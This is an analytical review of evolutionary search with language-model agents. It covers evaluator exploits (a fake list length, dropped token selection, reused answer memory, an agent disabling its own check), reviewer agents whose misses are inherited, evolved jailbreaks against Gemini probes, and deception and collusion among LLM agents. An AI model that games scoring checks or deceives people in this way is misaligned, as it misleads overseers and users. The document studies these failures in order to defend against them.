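### Outputs that the evaluator didn't check

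*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* reports on 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 AlphaEvolve experiments in three months. Evaluator exploits were a frequent cause of failure. One user said a program made its own kind of list and "updated the meaning of length".

AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but a candidate program can still get a false score through the object it returns. When a Python program checks an object's length, Python runs code that belongs to the object. Suppose an evaluator rewards returning more points and counts them by checking the result's length. A candidate can return ten points in a list whose own code gives the length as 1,000. This works because the evaluator doesn't require an ordinary list. It could enforce that requirement by copying the result into a plain table of numbers before measuring anything.

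A cruder omission appears in *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026). As a language model processes a long prompt, it stores numbers for every token in the KV cache. The cache can take up more memory than the model, so engineers want rules that discard most of it with little loss of accuracy. The team used OpenEvolve to evolve programs that score each token and keep only the highest-scoring ones. Fitness was the model's accuracy on RULER, a test of how well a model handles long texts.

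In an early set of four runs, two reported a score of 95.6, which was suspicious because the model gets the same score when it discards nothing. The original program sorted the tokens from worst to best and kept the required number from the end. The evolved programs still sorted the tokens but had lost the few characters of code that selected the best ones, so they kept the whole cache. The evaluator didn't count how many tokens a program kept.

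When Poudel and colleagues restored the missing code and reran both programs, the scores were 68.2 and 27.0. These drops overstate how much the exploit had raised the scores, because the search had required programs to discard 83% of the cache and the new test required 88%. That change alone lowered the score of ChunkKV, an established method, from 85.1 to 69.2.

The exploit returned in a later run of 1,500 iterations. Comments in the code marked which part the language model could edit, and the function that picked the tokens was outside that part. But OpenEvolve applied edits anywhere in the file, and its standard prompt didn't include the restriction. By iteration 1,073, the run had produced a legitimate program that scored 90.7, close to the 91.2 of the team's best design. By iteration 1,264, a program that again kept every token had taken first place with a score of 95.6, and the search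 didn't retain the legitimate one.

The model that wrote these edits was fairly small, and during the long run it worked without a reasoning step. Dropping a few characters from the end of a line is a common slip, so the exploit required neither skill nor intent. Selection removes most slips because they lower the score, but it kept this one because it raised the score.

Poudel and colleagues now treat a wrong number of tokens as invalid output, which keeps the program out of the archive. They also propose rejecting edits outside the permitted part. These checks may leave a gap for rules that keep whole chunks of text, because their token count can't match the budget exactly. For these rules, the paper requires only that the positions be valid, distinct and equal in number across the texts processed together. A program that kept everything would meet those conditions if it could change how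 chunks are selected. Capping the count at the budget plus one chunk would rule this out.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested their defences by using AlphaEvolve to improve jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The evaluator counted a missing reply as a successful attack, and AlphaEvolve sometimes produced prompts so long that they crashed the servers. The team reduced the problem by counting missing replies as failures instead.

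Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels, the small programs that do calculations on graphics processors. In February 2025 the company announced that these kernels could run common operations 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. Outside users tested some of them and found that the claims didn't hold up. The company then acknowledged that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the check for correct answers. It said it had strengthened the evaluator and would revise its results.

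The evaluator had not made sure that the kernel itself produced the answer. If an evaluator calculates the correct answer first and then frees the memory that held it, a kernel that does no work may receive the same memory with the answer still in it. Running the kernel first, or overwriting the memory with meaningless numbers, prevents this.

A program can check conditions like these exactly and with little computation. Counting the transactions would likewise have stopped the scheduler that handled 3 out of 300. But somebody has to think of the conditions, and in most of these cases people did so only after a search had exploited the missing check.

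### What held-out tests catch

A held-out test uses data that played no part in selection. It can show that a high score was partly luck, or that the program achieved it by doing worse on something the score didn't measure.

Kramár and colleagues used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These probes are small classifiers that read the internal activity of Google's Gemini model while it processes a prompt, and they require far less computation than prompting another language model. The researchers gave AlphaEvolve a simple probe design, and it generated and scored about 2,500 variants. The table compares the original with two evolved designs on test prompts that were not used for training or validation.

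| Error | Original design | Evolved, early in the run | Evolved, end of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed in long prompts | 87.9% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Attacks missed in short prompts | 10.0% | 9.3% | 9.7% |
| Existing jailbreaks missed | 2.4% | 42.3% | 11.3% |
| False alarms on ordinary long prompts | 0.0% | 1.1% | 1.7% |
| Weighted error over all test sets | 3.5% | 2.9% | 2.5% |

The final design is a real improvement overall, but a smaller one than expected from the search scores. Kramár and colleagues attribute much of the early progress to noise. A probe's quality depends partly on the random numbers used to start its training, so the search had been selecting for lucky starts. They reduced the noise by training each design several times within the evaluator. The test prompts also differ in kind from the validation prompts, which could explain some of the gap.

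The search score left out existing jailbreaks and false alarms on long prompts, and the evolved designs did worse than the original on both. The increase in false alarms is a simple tradeoff, since the original rarely raised them because it hardly reacted to long prompts at all. The jailbreak result is harder to explain. It would be expected if selection for other abilities also changed a correlated trait, but two designs are too few to establish this. A neutral control would show whether the edits alone made performance worse.

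Another odd trait probably came from the mutation operator. Late in the run, the best programs had comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Comments don't affect how a program runs, so they gave these programs no direct advantage in selection. Kramár and colleagues think the likely cause was one of the prompts, which asked the model for crazy ideas nobody else would think of.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's improvement was also smaller on a wider test. On the 50 Polyglot tasks used during the search, its score rose from 14% to 38%, a gain of 24 percentage points. On the full benchmark, the gain was 16.5 points. The full benchmark includes those 50 tasks, so the gain on the remaining tasks must be even smaller.

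Zhang and colleagues also tested the best agent from each benchmark on the other benchmark. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, almost as much as the agent evolved on Polyglot. The agent evolved on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, compared with 20% for the original agent, a difference of about nine tasks out of 200 that could easily be chance. When the researchers replaced the model inside the SWE-bench agent with the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the tasks, while the original agent solved 19% with the same model. These tests make it unlikely that the SWE-bench gain came mainly from an exploit specific to that benchmark or to one model.

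A held-out test catches an exploit only if the exploit fails on that test. A program that keeps the whole cache will score just as well on new texts, because it doesn't do the task on any text. Running the winners again only removes the effect of luck, and the cache programs' scores fell because the team had also repaired the programs. Kramár and colleagues recommend tracking extra measures that the search doesn't optimise, which helps detect both exploits and lucky scores. The number of tokens kept would have been one such measure.

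### Reviewing the set-up and reviewing the programs

Nobody can list every condition in advance, so some teams ask a language model to look for exploits. The AlphaEvolve interface described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* includes a critique agent that looks for them before a search begins. AlphaEvolve's developers wrote a prompt describing the exploits they had seen most often, and the agent checks whether the problem statement, starting program or evaluator would allow them. Users can also run the evaluator on a small scale and inspect the results before starting a full search.

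*Intentmaking and Sensemaking* calls the critique agent effective at spotting common problems, but exploits remained common during the searches. One user said that when a run seemed to be doing well, often "it was cheating". The paper doesn't count how many faults the agent caught, missed or wrongly reported, and it says the evidence for its interface tools is limited. The agent can only recognise faults that resemble those described in its prompt, so it can miss new ones that the search finds. In practice, users ran short trial searches, checked the results, corrected the evaluator and started again.

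Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026), in *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, added a code review step to the search. In their system, Vesper, a coding agent writes each new program. After the evaluator scores the program, a second agent reads the code and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scoring. Programs flagged as exploits can't become parents.

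Vesper was tested on packing 26 circles into a square. Two models were tried as the program writer, and the cheaper one was always the reviewer. In some runs, the writer could also search a database of earlier attempts. Each set-up had two runs of 40 million tokens.

| Writer | Database | Reviewer | Programs per run | Flagged | Highest recorded score | Best valid score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
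| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | Yes | 568 | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63110 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | Yes | No | 742 | – | over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-codex | No | No | 452 | – | over 10 billion | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | Yes | 87 | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.61232 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | Yes | No | 90 | – | 2.63598 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.62721 |
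| GPT-5.1-codex-mini | No | No | 110 | – | 2.63586 | 2.63586 |

The reviewer stopped the crudest exploits. Without it, the stronger model's runs produced scores in the billions, and with it, no impossible score remained. But the best valid score with the reviewer was equal in one of the four comparisons and lower in the other three. Ishibashi and colleagues write that the stronger model did better with review than without, but their table doesn't support this. Reviewing also uses tokens, and the stronger model's runs produced about a quarter fewer programs with it.

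Surprisingly, the unreviewed runs found packings as good as any in the table, even though a program with a score in the billions should account for most of the copying. Vesper draws 30% of its parents from the lower-scoring programs, which may have kept legitimate designs in use. The exploits may also have appeared late by chance, since each set-up had only two runs.

Ishibashi and colleagues don't report how many flags were false alarms. The reviewer read about 376 of the weaker model's programs and flagged none, so the false-alarm rate for programs of that kind is probably below 1%. But the stronger model may write more unusual legitimate programs, which could be easier to mistake for exploits.

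They conclude that more capable models produce more exploits. Without a reviewer, only the stronger model produced impossible scores, which supports this conclusion. But the evidence covers only one task and two models, and the exploit in the cache study came from a much weaker model. The conclusion probably holds best for exploits that require the model writing the program to understand the evaluator.

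For this task, arithmetic would have caught the worst cases more cheaply than a second agent. Circles that don't overlap inside a square of area 1 have a total area of at most 1. For a given total area, the sum of the radii is largest when all 26 circles are the same size, so it can't exceed

√(26/π) ≈ 2.88

Any higher score must be an exploit. Ishibashi and colleagues excluded scores above 3 when they reported the unreviewed runs, but they applied that limit afterwards, so programs that exceeded it could still be chosen as parents. A reviewer is more useful against programs whose scores are only slightly too good, but the experiment gives little information about those.

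### Why a check inside the loop can favour exploits it misses

Suppose a search uses tournaments of two, and 1% of its programs have exploits that tie for the highest score. With no reviewer, exploits make up 99.4% of the population after nine generations. If a reviewer removes nine out of ten of these exploits at the start, but misses all the descendants of any exploit it missed, the surviving exploits start at 0.1% and still outscore every legitimate program. They reach 40% after nine generations and 98% after twelve.

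Removing 90% of the exploits delays the takeover by about three generations. More generally, if a reviewer misses one exploit in *f*, the delay is log₂ *f* generations. Even a reviewer that misses one in a thousand delays the takeover by only about ten generations.

The reviewer also changes which exploits become common. Without it, nine-tenths of the exploits in the final population would be recognisable to a reviewer, and a person reading a few programs might well notice them. With it, almost every program has an exploit that the reviewer can't recognise. The number of flags falls towards zero, just as it would if the programs had stopped using exploits. The Avida organisms that stopped replicating only when tested spread in much the same way.

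This depends on the misses being inherited. A reviewer that judged every child afresh and missed 10% of exploits at random would work much better. In tournaments of two, a rare program with the top score leaves about two children per generation. If each child had a 10% chance of passing review, an average of 0.2 would survive and the program's line would die out. In tournaments of size *s*, the program leaves about *s* children, so a random miss rate *m* is low enough if *sm* is below 1.

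Real reviewers are probably closer to the inherited case, because a language model that reads nearly the same code twice will usually reach the same verdict. Ishibashi and colleagues didn't measure this. Researchers could measure it by planting known exploits, letting the search make small edits to them, and recording how often the reviewer gives a child the same verdict as its parent.

The agent that removed its markers is an extreme case of a detection failure that descendants can inherit. It disabled the check in its own code, so any child that copied this code would also have passed the check.

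An exact check is much safer to use during the search than one that relies on judgment. A correct count of the retained tokens catches every violation of the condition it checks, so selection can't favour programs that slip past it, though they may still exploit other parts of the evaluator. For a check that relies on judgment, one option is to keep a second, different reviewer out of the search and use it only on the final programs. Selection won't have favoured the exploits that this reviewer misses, unless the reviewer used during the search misses them too, which may well happen if the two run on similar models.

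The separation is hard to maintain if people correct the evaluator after each failure and restart, as AlphaEvolve's users did. Each correction removes the exploits somebody noticed and leaves the rest, so the inspector gradually becomes part of the selection. This happens far more slowly than it would with a reviewer inside the loop, because a person might restart a search a dozen times while the search scores thousands of programs. The corrections are still worth making, but the last inspection is more informative if somebody new does it.

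## Controlled experiments on populations of agents under selection

Researchers can test whether an unwanted trait comes from selection, the mutation operator or the first candidates by running the same population many times and changing only the rule that decides which members reproduce. Roboticists and biologists did this with simulated robots well before anyone could do it with language-model agents.

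### Honest and deceptive lights

In *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots* (2007), Floreano, Mitri and colleagues placed groups of ten simulated robots in a square arena, three metres wide, with a food source and a poison source. Both glowed red, and a robot could tell them apart only by driving onto the coloured paper underneath. Every twentieth of a second, a robot gained a point if it was at the food and lost a point if it was at the poison. Each robot could also switch on a ring of blue lights, visible to the others, without penalty. Only eight robots fitted around the food, so a robot that attracted others risked losing its place.

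A small neural network with 30 connections controlled each robot, and the genome set the strength of each connection. The genomes started out random, so the blue light had no meaning at first. The team bred 100 colonies of ten robots for 500 generations. The robots in a colony were either clones or unrelated, and the parents of each new generation were either the best fifth of all individual robots or the members of the best fifth of colonies. The team ran each of the four combinations 20 times with the blue lights working and 20 times with them disabled.

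| Colony members | Parents come from | Where robots lit up | Foraging compared with lights disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clones | The best colonies | Near the food (12 runs) or near the poison (8 runs) | Better |
| Clones | The best individuals | Near the food or, less reliably, near the poison | Better |
| Unrelated | The best colonies | Near the food or, less reliably, near the poison | Better |
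| Unrelated | The best individuals | Away from the food | Worse |

In colonies where robots lit up near the food, others evolved to approach blue light, and where they lit up near the poison, others mostly evolved to avoid it. Among clones from the best colonies, the food signal worked better, with an average score of 260 compared with 197 for the poison signal. Yet none of these runs switched signals in the last 200 generations, even those that used the poison signal. Changing only the signal or only the response would have made robots misinterpret the light.

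When the robots were unrelated and competed as individuals, they tended to light up far from the food in all 20 runs. In 17 of these runs, robots still approached blue light, and the colonies did worse than colonies without lights. Floreano and colleagues call this deceptive signalling. The term describes the effect of the light and doesn't imply that a network with 30 connections intends anything.

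The four treatments differed in foraging performance even when the robots' lights were disabled. Clones from the best colonies foraged best. Unrelated robots from the best colonies foraged worst, probably because a poor forager in a good colony reproduced as often as a good one. The runs with disabled lights were therefore needed to separate the value of signalling from the efficiency of selection.

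### Why robots kept giving the food away

Floreano and colleagues suggested an explanation for why robots approached a misleading light. In their account, the first robots lit up at random, and the area around the food was bluer because robots gathered there. Blue light was therefore a useful cue, and robots evolved to follow it before others evolved to exploit that behaviour.

Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009), in *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, tested this with unrelated robots that competed as individuals. In one version, every robot emitted blue light at random half the time, regardless of its genes, so a feeding robot couldn't avoid revealing its position. From the third generation on, there was more blue light near the food than elsewhere, and robots soon evolved to approach the light.

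In the other version, the robots' use of the light could evolve. Mitri and colleagues scored how well the direction of the light predicted the direction of the food, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose to about 0.12 by generation 16, then fell steeply over the next 30 generations as robots lit up less, especially near the food. But it never reached zero, and robots remained slightly attracted to blue light until the end.

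Mitri and colleagues explain this with a feedback loop. Once the light gives little information, few robots follow it, so a robot that lights up while feeding loses little. Selection against the behaviour then weakens, while mutation keeps reintroducing it. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never lit up near the food, but 11.2% did so more than half the time. The direct evidence for the feedback is modest, since the correlation between the attraction to blue light and the strength of selection against lighting up near food averaged 0.13 and was significant in 11 of 20 runs.

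Neither study included a neutral control, but that matters less here than it would with language models. A robot with random genes lights up about half the time, so mutation alone would push the rate back towards one half and couldn't explain a steady decline. Drift would also have taken 20 separate populations in different directions.

Relatedness has a similar effect on other kinds of help. *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* (Floreano and Keller, 2010) describes groups of ten robots that pushed tokens towards a wall. A small token gave one point to the robot that pushed it. A large token needed at least two robots and gave one point to every member of the group. When both kinds were available, unrelated robots always specialised in small tokens, although each large one was worth ten points to the group. Related robots pushed the large tokens even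 though this lowered their own scores. According to Winfield, the results quantitatively matched Hamilton's rule, which states that helping evolves when the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by its relatedness to the helper, exceeds the loss to the helper.

### Two markets for arithmetic

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest experiment so far on selection among language-model agents.

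The population consists of 20 copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 that differ only in their system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before its task. In each of 25 rounds, all 20 agents get the same problem, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936), and submit an answer. Every agent in the two markets starts with 1,000 units of money and earns 100 for any answer, right or wrong. The rest depends on the condition:

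- In the accuracy market, a wrong answer costs 500 units and text is free.
- In the token market, a wrong answer costs nothing, but every token the agent writes costs one unit.
- In the neutral control there is no money, and the computer removes two agents at random each round.

An agent whose balance falls below zero leaves the market. To replace it, the computer picks a parent from the five survivors with the highest profit per round and has Claude rewrite the parent's prompt "with variation". In the neutral control, the parent is a random member of the population. Each of the three conditions had ten runs and used the same sets of problems.

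At the start, agents lost units at about the same rate in both markets. An agent that is right 37% of the time loses an average of 215 units per round in the accuracy market, and one that writes 309 tokens loses 209 units per round in the token market. Either would go bankrupt in about five rounds.

| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round | Founding lineages left, out of 20 | Share of the largest lineage |
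|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy market | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 | 5.1 | 47% |
| Token market | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 | 1.3 | 93% |
| Neutral control | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 | 6.7 | 32% |

The prompts that evolved in the accuracy market include instructions to work step by step and check calculations, while those from the token market include "You are a silent calculator" and "Do not write a single word".

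### Why accuracy collapsed

The token market didn't penalise accuracy, but accuracy still ended at 10%, compared with 67% in the neutral control. If selection had merely stopped favouring accuracy, the two figures should have been similar, so selection must have pushed accuracy down indirectly.

Across all 1,751 prompts, the correlation between an agent's average token use and its average accuracy was 0.82, so about two-thirds of the variation in accuracy was associated with variation in length (r² ≈ 0.67). Accuracy depended on length because Pilgrim and colleagues had switched off the model's separate reasoning step, so it could work through problems only in its reply, where every token cost money. Few systems can multiply five-digit numbers reliably without intermediate steps. Selection for short replies removed these steps, and accuracy fell too, as the breeder's equation predicts for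 correlated traits.

The correlation was 0.78 in the neutral control, so selection didn't create it. Testing the mutation operator alone could have revealed it before the market opened.

A skill can also disappear just because selection no longer maintains it. Floreano and Keller describe robot predators that lost the ability to avoid walls because they had become so good at catching robot prey that they almost always did so before they could hit a wall. Without a neutral control, the fall in accuracy might have been mistaken for this kind of loss.

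### What the neutral control changes

The rise from 38% to 67% in the neutral control was not statistically significant after Pilgrim and colleagues corrected for 12 tests (*p* = 0.117). It may still reflect a mutation bias, because the original prompt was two sentences long and a model rewriting such a short prompt may tend to add instructions about care and method. Differences between the problems could also have contributed, because each run had only one problem per round and the ten problems in the first round were different from the ten in the last. Comparing the three conditions within the last round avoids this, since they all had the same problems.

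Accuracy rose by 57 points in the accuracy market but ended only 27 points above the neutral control. In the token market, it fell by 27 points but ended 57 points below the control. Selection may therefore have had a smaller effect in the accuracy market than the raw changes suggest, and a larger effect in the token market.

The correction is probably too large for the accuracy market. That market replaced an average of 0.74 agents per round, compared with 2 in the neutral control, so a biased mutation operator had fewer chances to affect the population. The token market replaced 1.99, so the neutral control is a much closer match for it.

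Token use in the accuracy market rose to 443, but this is not significantly more than the neutral control's 383, so selection may not have caused the increase. The experiment therefore demonstrates a correlated response only to selection for brevity, which reduced accuracy.

In the neutral control, chance alone eliminated about 13 of the 20 founding lineages, but more than one always survived. In eight of the ten token-market runs, the whole final population descended from one founder, although the rate of replacement was nearly the same. Anything else in the winning founder's prompt could have spread along with its brevity.

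### Agents that could not have schemed

Pilgrim and colleagues never told the agents how the market paid, that they could go bankrupt, or how well they had performed. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds and couldn't communicate. The model that rewrote the prompts wasn't given the rules either. In the first round, nothing an agent read indicated which market it was in. The markets influenced later agents only by determining which prompts the computer copied.

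So the difference between the markets can't be due to agents working out the rules and exploiting them. An agent in the late token market was following an instruction to answer without working. Inspecting that agent alone would show only that it obeyed a bad prompt, and testing the underlying model before the run would not have revealed the problem. In real markets, many agents will know the prices they face and may strategise, so selection and strategy can act together.

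The market's design also contributed to the collapse, because it paid for wrong answers. This is a gap in the fitness function, like those in the case reports, and a customer who checked the answers would close it. At the final averages, a careful agent writes 443 tokens and is wrong 6% of the time, while a terse one writes 160 and is wrong 90% of the time. If the token market also fined agents for each error, the careful agent would be more profitable once the fine exceeded about 340 units, although both would lose money unless the payment for answers also rose. Pilgrim and colleagues suggest testing a market that prices both traits. They also point out that customers in some fields can't or don't check the work.

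The experiment used one model and one type of task, and the team tuned the mutation instruction, population size and number of rounds in a pilot. They chose arithmetic because the link between written working and accuracy was already known. The experiment is good evidence that selection can degrade a trait nobody included in the selection score, but it can't show how often traits are linked this strongly in other work.

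### Cooperation over generations

An earlier experiment, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), gave agents much more information. Its 12 agents play a donor game, each starting with 10 units of a resource. In each of 12 rounds, one member of a pair may give some of its resource to the other, who receives twice that amount. If everyone always gives everything, the average holding ends at 30,720 units, but an agent can do better for itself by receiving and not giving. No two agents meet twice, so cooperation depends on reputation. Donors see what the recipient and some earlier players gave in up to three previous rounds.

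The six richest agents survive to the next generation. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and scores, then write their own strategies. Vallinder and Hughes ran the experiment five times with each of three models, for ten generations each time. Average wealth grew over the generations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not reliably grow with Gemini 1.5 Flash, and declined slightly with GPT-4o.

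Even with Claude, cooperation took hold in only three of the five runs. In those runs, first-generation agents gave on average 50%, 53% and 54% of their resources, compared with 44% and 47% in the two that failed. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that cooperation can't get started if initial generosity is below some threshold. That is plausible, but even if initial generosity made no difference, there would be a one in ten chance that the two least generous runs were the two that failed.

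In a further variant, donors could spend their own resources to reduce a recipient's by twice as much. Claude's agents became richer on average and almost never used this option. Gemini's agents used it in 14% of encounters and became much poorer.

It is unclear how much of this was due to selection. In the most successful Claude run, survivors were more generous than the agents they outlasted in six of ten generations. Chance alone would produce six or more such generations 38% of the time. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, whereas new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that such a mutation bias could explain the results. A control without selection would keep six agents at random and present their strategies to new agents in the same words.

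The agents also knew the rules, including that the best half would survive, so a new agent could reason its way to a better strategy without selection. The experiment compares whole societies of agents quite well, but it doesn't separate the effect of selection from the effects of biased copying and reasoning, and all three models are now old.

### Rewriting instructions without a population

Cooperation can be undesirable, as in Vallinder and Hughes's example of agents for rival firms that keep prices high together. Tian (2026), in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, studied markets with two sellers. A separate language model repeatedly revised strategic guidance that both sellers shared. The sellers learned to collude without an explicit agreement, and coordinated better than sellers without the optimised guidance. The guidance also worked in markets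 that weren't used to optimise it.

That last result makes it unlikely that the guidance merely fitted one set of markets. But the sellers shared this guidance, which rival firms normally would not, much as the clones in the robot colonies shared a genome. The experiment shows what a common adviser can bring about, but it doesn't test whether independent sellers would reach the same arrangement through competition. Testing that would require giving sellers separate instructions and copying whichever ones earned more.

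In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents revise their own instructions. Two agents bid for a contract, and each has a private profile of its real abilities and costs. A client, played by GPT-4o, chooses between them based on their public statements. A second GPT-4o agent sees the private profiles and counts false claims. After a session, the bidder reflects on it and rewrites its instructions once. The study covers 50 scenarios and six models.

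When the instructions did not mention deception, all six models won more often after the rewrite and deceived in a larger share of their turns. GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48%, and the share of its turns containing a falsehood rose from 64% to 78%. The models already made at least one false claim in 84% to 94% of sessions before any rewriting, so the experiment shows an existing tendency growing stronger.

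Ying and colleagues describe deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once nearly everyone in a population uses it, a rare alternative can't spread. Their design can't test this because successful agents leave no copies and each agent revises itself only once. They also call a version "neutral" in which agents reflect without advice about honesty, but it isn't a neutral control because those agents still try to win. A better comparison would have agents rewrite their instructions without learning who won.

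The results for honesty are mixed. When guided to be truthful, Gemini 2.5 Pro won every bid, which gives little reason to think that honesty is a losing strategy. But its false claims rose to more than five per session, even as the share of turns containing any fell to about 40%. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher count as more intense rhetoric, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. Either the guidance failed to make the agent honest, or the auditor counted some forceful but truthful statements as lies.

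Strategies that an agent developed when guided to deceive also transferred better to nine new scenarios. Qwen3-Max won all nine with such a strategy and 67% with an honest one, a gap equivalent to three scenarios. Because GPT-4o was always the client, the strategies may partly reflect what persuades that model.

### Simulations of survival pressure

Some simulations put agents under pressure to survive. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) describes one in which 16 agents running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet gather food on a grid and can move, trade or attack. Each agent must consume a fixed amount of food per turn and dies when it runs out. The title refers to a finding in psychology that performance is best at a moderate level of stress.

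| Food cost per turn | Turns before the game ended | Trades | Trades per turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (two runs) | 60 and 60 | 11 and 12 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 60 | 12 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 60 | 29 | 0.48 |
| 6 | 58 | 16 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 20 | 8 | 0.40 |

Pasichnyk concludes that cooperation peaks under medium pressure. But the peak depends on a single run, and the total at the highest cost is low largely because the game was short. Per turn, agents at a cost of 7 traded about twice as often as those at a cost of 2, even though fewer of them were alive. The design also doesn't test evolution, since no traits were inherited. Agents died but left no offspring in these games, and every new game started afresh.

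A further run allowed agents to reproduce, with half of them proposing and the other half choosing. It had no attacks, compared with 76 in a survival game with the same food cost. Pasichnyk credits this reproductive pressure with removing aggression and producing communication. But the grid was smaller and the game shorter than in the survival game, and agents in the survival games could not send messages. The single run also produced only three offspring, so selection had little opportunity to change anything. The agents were more likely responding to the new rules in their prompts.

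In *Survival is the Only Reward*, Dodgson, Alhajir and colleagues (2026) let success shape later behaviour through training. A small open model, Qwen 2.5 7B, explores a simulated computer network and writes code to free up storage space. The system keeps the attempts that gain space and trains the model further on them, a process called fine-tuning. The new version then generates the next set of attempts. In tests of one lineage, the average space gained per run rose from 5.2 gigabytes for the original model to 18.1 after the first fine-tuning and 25.6 by the thirteenth version.

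Here selection acts on attempts, not on a population of competing agents, and gradient training on the selected attempts then changes the model's behaviour. Even rejected attempts may teach the model something about the network, so a comparison with fine-tuning on a random sample of attempts would show how much of the improvement comes from selection.

Dodgson and colleagues go too far in arguing that using storage as a physical resource makes it impossible to optimise a proxy. They chose storage as the measure of success and prompted the model to free up space. Unlike a real organism that destroys its surroundings, a model that damages a network beyond use gets another from the system, so it loses only the rest of that run.

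### Fine-tuning for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) also changed the models through training. The models competed to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users, and fine-tuning then reinforced what these audiences preferred.

| Setting | Competitive gain | Increase in unwanted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% more sales | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
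| Elections | 4.9% higher vote share | 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Social media | 7.5% more engagement | 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more promotion of harmful behaviour |

These effects appeared even though the models were explicitly instructed to be truthful. The largest figure means that disinformation nearly tripled, which could be a rise from 1% of posts to 2.9% or from 20% to 58%, with very different practical consequences. The audiences were also simulated, so the results depend on how closely their preferences resemble those of real people.

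As in the token market, pressure on one trait also changed another, but the two changes cannot be corrected in the same way. In the token market, the prompts evolved while the underlying model stayed the same, so anyone could read the prompts, find the instruction to stay silent and delete it. Fine-tuning spreads the change across a model's weights, where there is no sentence to delete, and the instructions to be truthful did not prevent the change.

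## Arguments from biology about AI that evolves outside human control

In the experiments described so far, somebody could always stop the run, change the rules or delete the population. Biologists, philosophers and AI researchers have asked what would happen if AI systems kept multiplying when nobody could do those things. No such population exists to study, so they argue from animals, plants and microbes. Most of the biology is well established, and they disagree mainly about which part of it AI resembles.

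### What breeders get

Breeders decide which hens reproduce, yet they have bred hens that kill one another. When several hens share a cage, one that pecks and bullies the others may lay more eggs than they do, so a breeder who breeds from the best individual layers can end up selecting bullies. William Muir instead put hens with the same father in each cage and kept or rejected each cage as a group, as he describes in *Group Selection for Adaptation to Multiple-Hen Cages* (1996).

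The share of hens in these shared cages that died within a year fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the fourth. Yearly output per hen placed in a cage rose from 91 eggs to 237, mostly because the hens lived longer (348 days on average, up from 169). Muir's unselected hens lived one to a cage, so they don't show how much of the improvement came from other changes between years. A companion study by James Craig and Muir made a fairer comparison in 12-hen cages. There, 20% of the group-selected hens died, compared with 54% of unselected hens and 89% of a commercial strain that breeders had selected mainly on individual performance. The commercial strain also had different ancestors, which may explain some of the gap.

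A hen's egg count does not measure her effect on the other hens. Similarly, the scores of the robots that competed as individuals and misled one another with their lights did not measure each robot's effect on the others.

Selection by people can also make animals gentler. In 1959 the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding farmed foxes in Siberia, choosing parents only for their tameness. Lyudmila Trut, who took over the experiment, reported in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) that 18% of pups were in the tamest class by the tenth generation and 35% by the twentieth. Foxes in this class sought out people and whimpered for attention. The team bred another line for aggression towards people, and it became more aggressive.

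Trut also described floppy ears, curled tails and white patches, which nobody had selected for. *Getting Back to Nature* (Gering, Incorvaia and colleagues, 2019) mentions one proposed explanation, that selection for tameness alters the development of cells from the neural crest, a structure in the embryo. The foxes did become tamer, but other biologists doubt that they show a link between tameness and these other traits. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Kathryn Lord and others, 2020) traces the foxes to Canadian fur farms, where breeders had already selected for behaviour and coat colour, and argues that some of the supposed side effects were older than the experiment.

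### What escapes people's control

People also drive the evolution of organisms they are trying to kill. An antibiotic kills susceptible bacteria and leaves any resistant ones with less competition. Baym, Lieberman and colleagues (2016), in *Spatiotemporal Microbial Evolution on Antibiotic Landscapes*, filmed this on a plate over a metre long, with bands of increasingly concentrated antibiotic. In under two weeks, bacteria spread from the drug-free ends into a band with about 1,000 times the dose that had stopped the original strain. They paused at the edge of each band until a mutant appeared that could grow in the higher concentration.

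Insects evolve resistance to pesticides in the same way, but farmers have found ways to slow it. Those who grow crops that make their own insecticide often plant some of the ordinary crop nearby. Susceptible insects survive there and mate with the resistant ones, which slows the spread of resistance.

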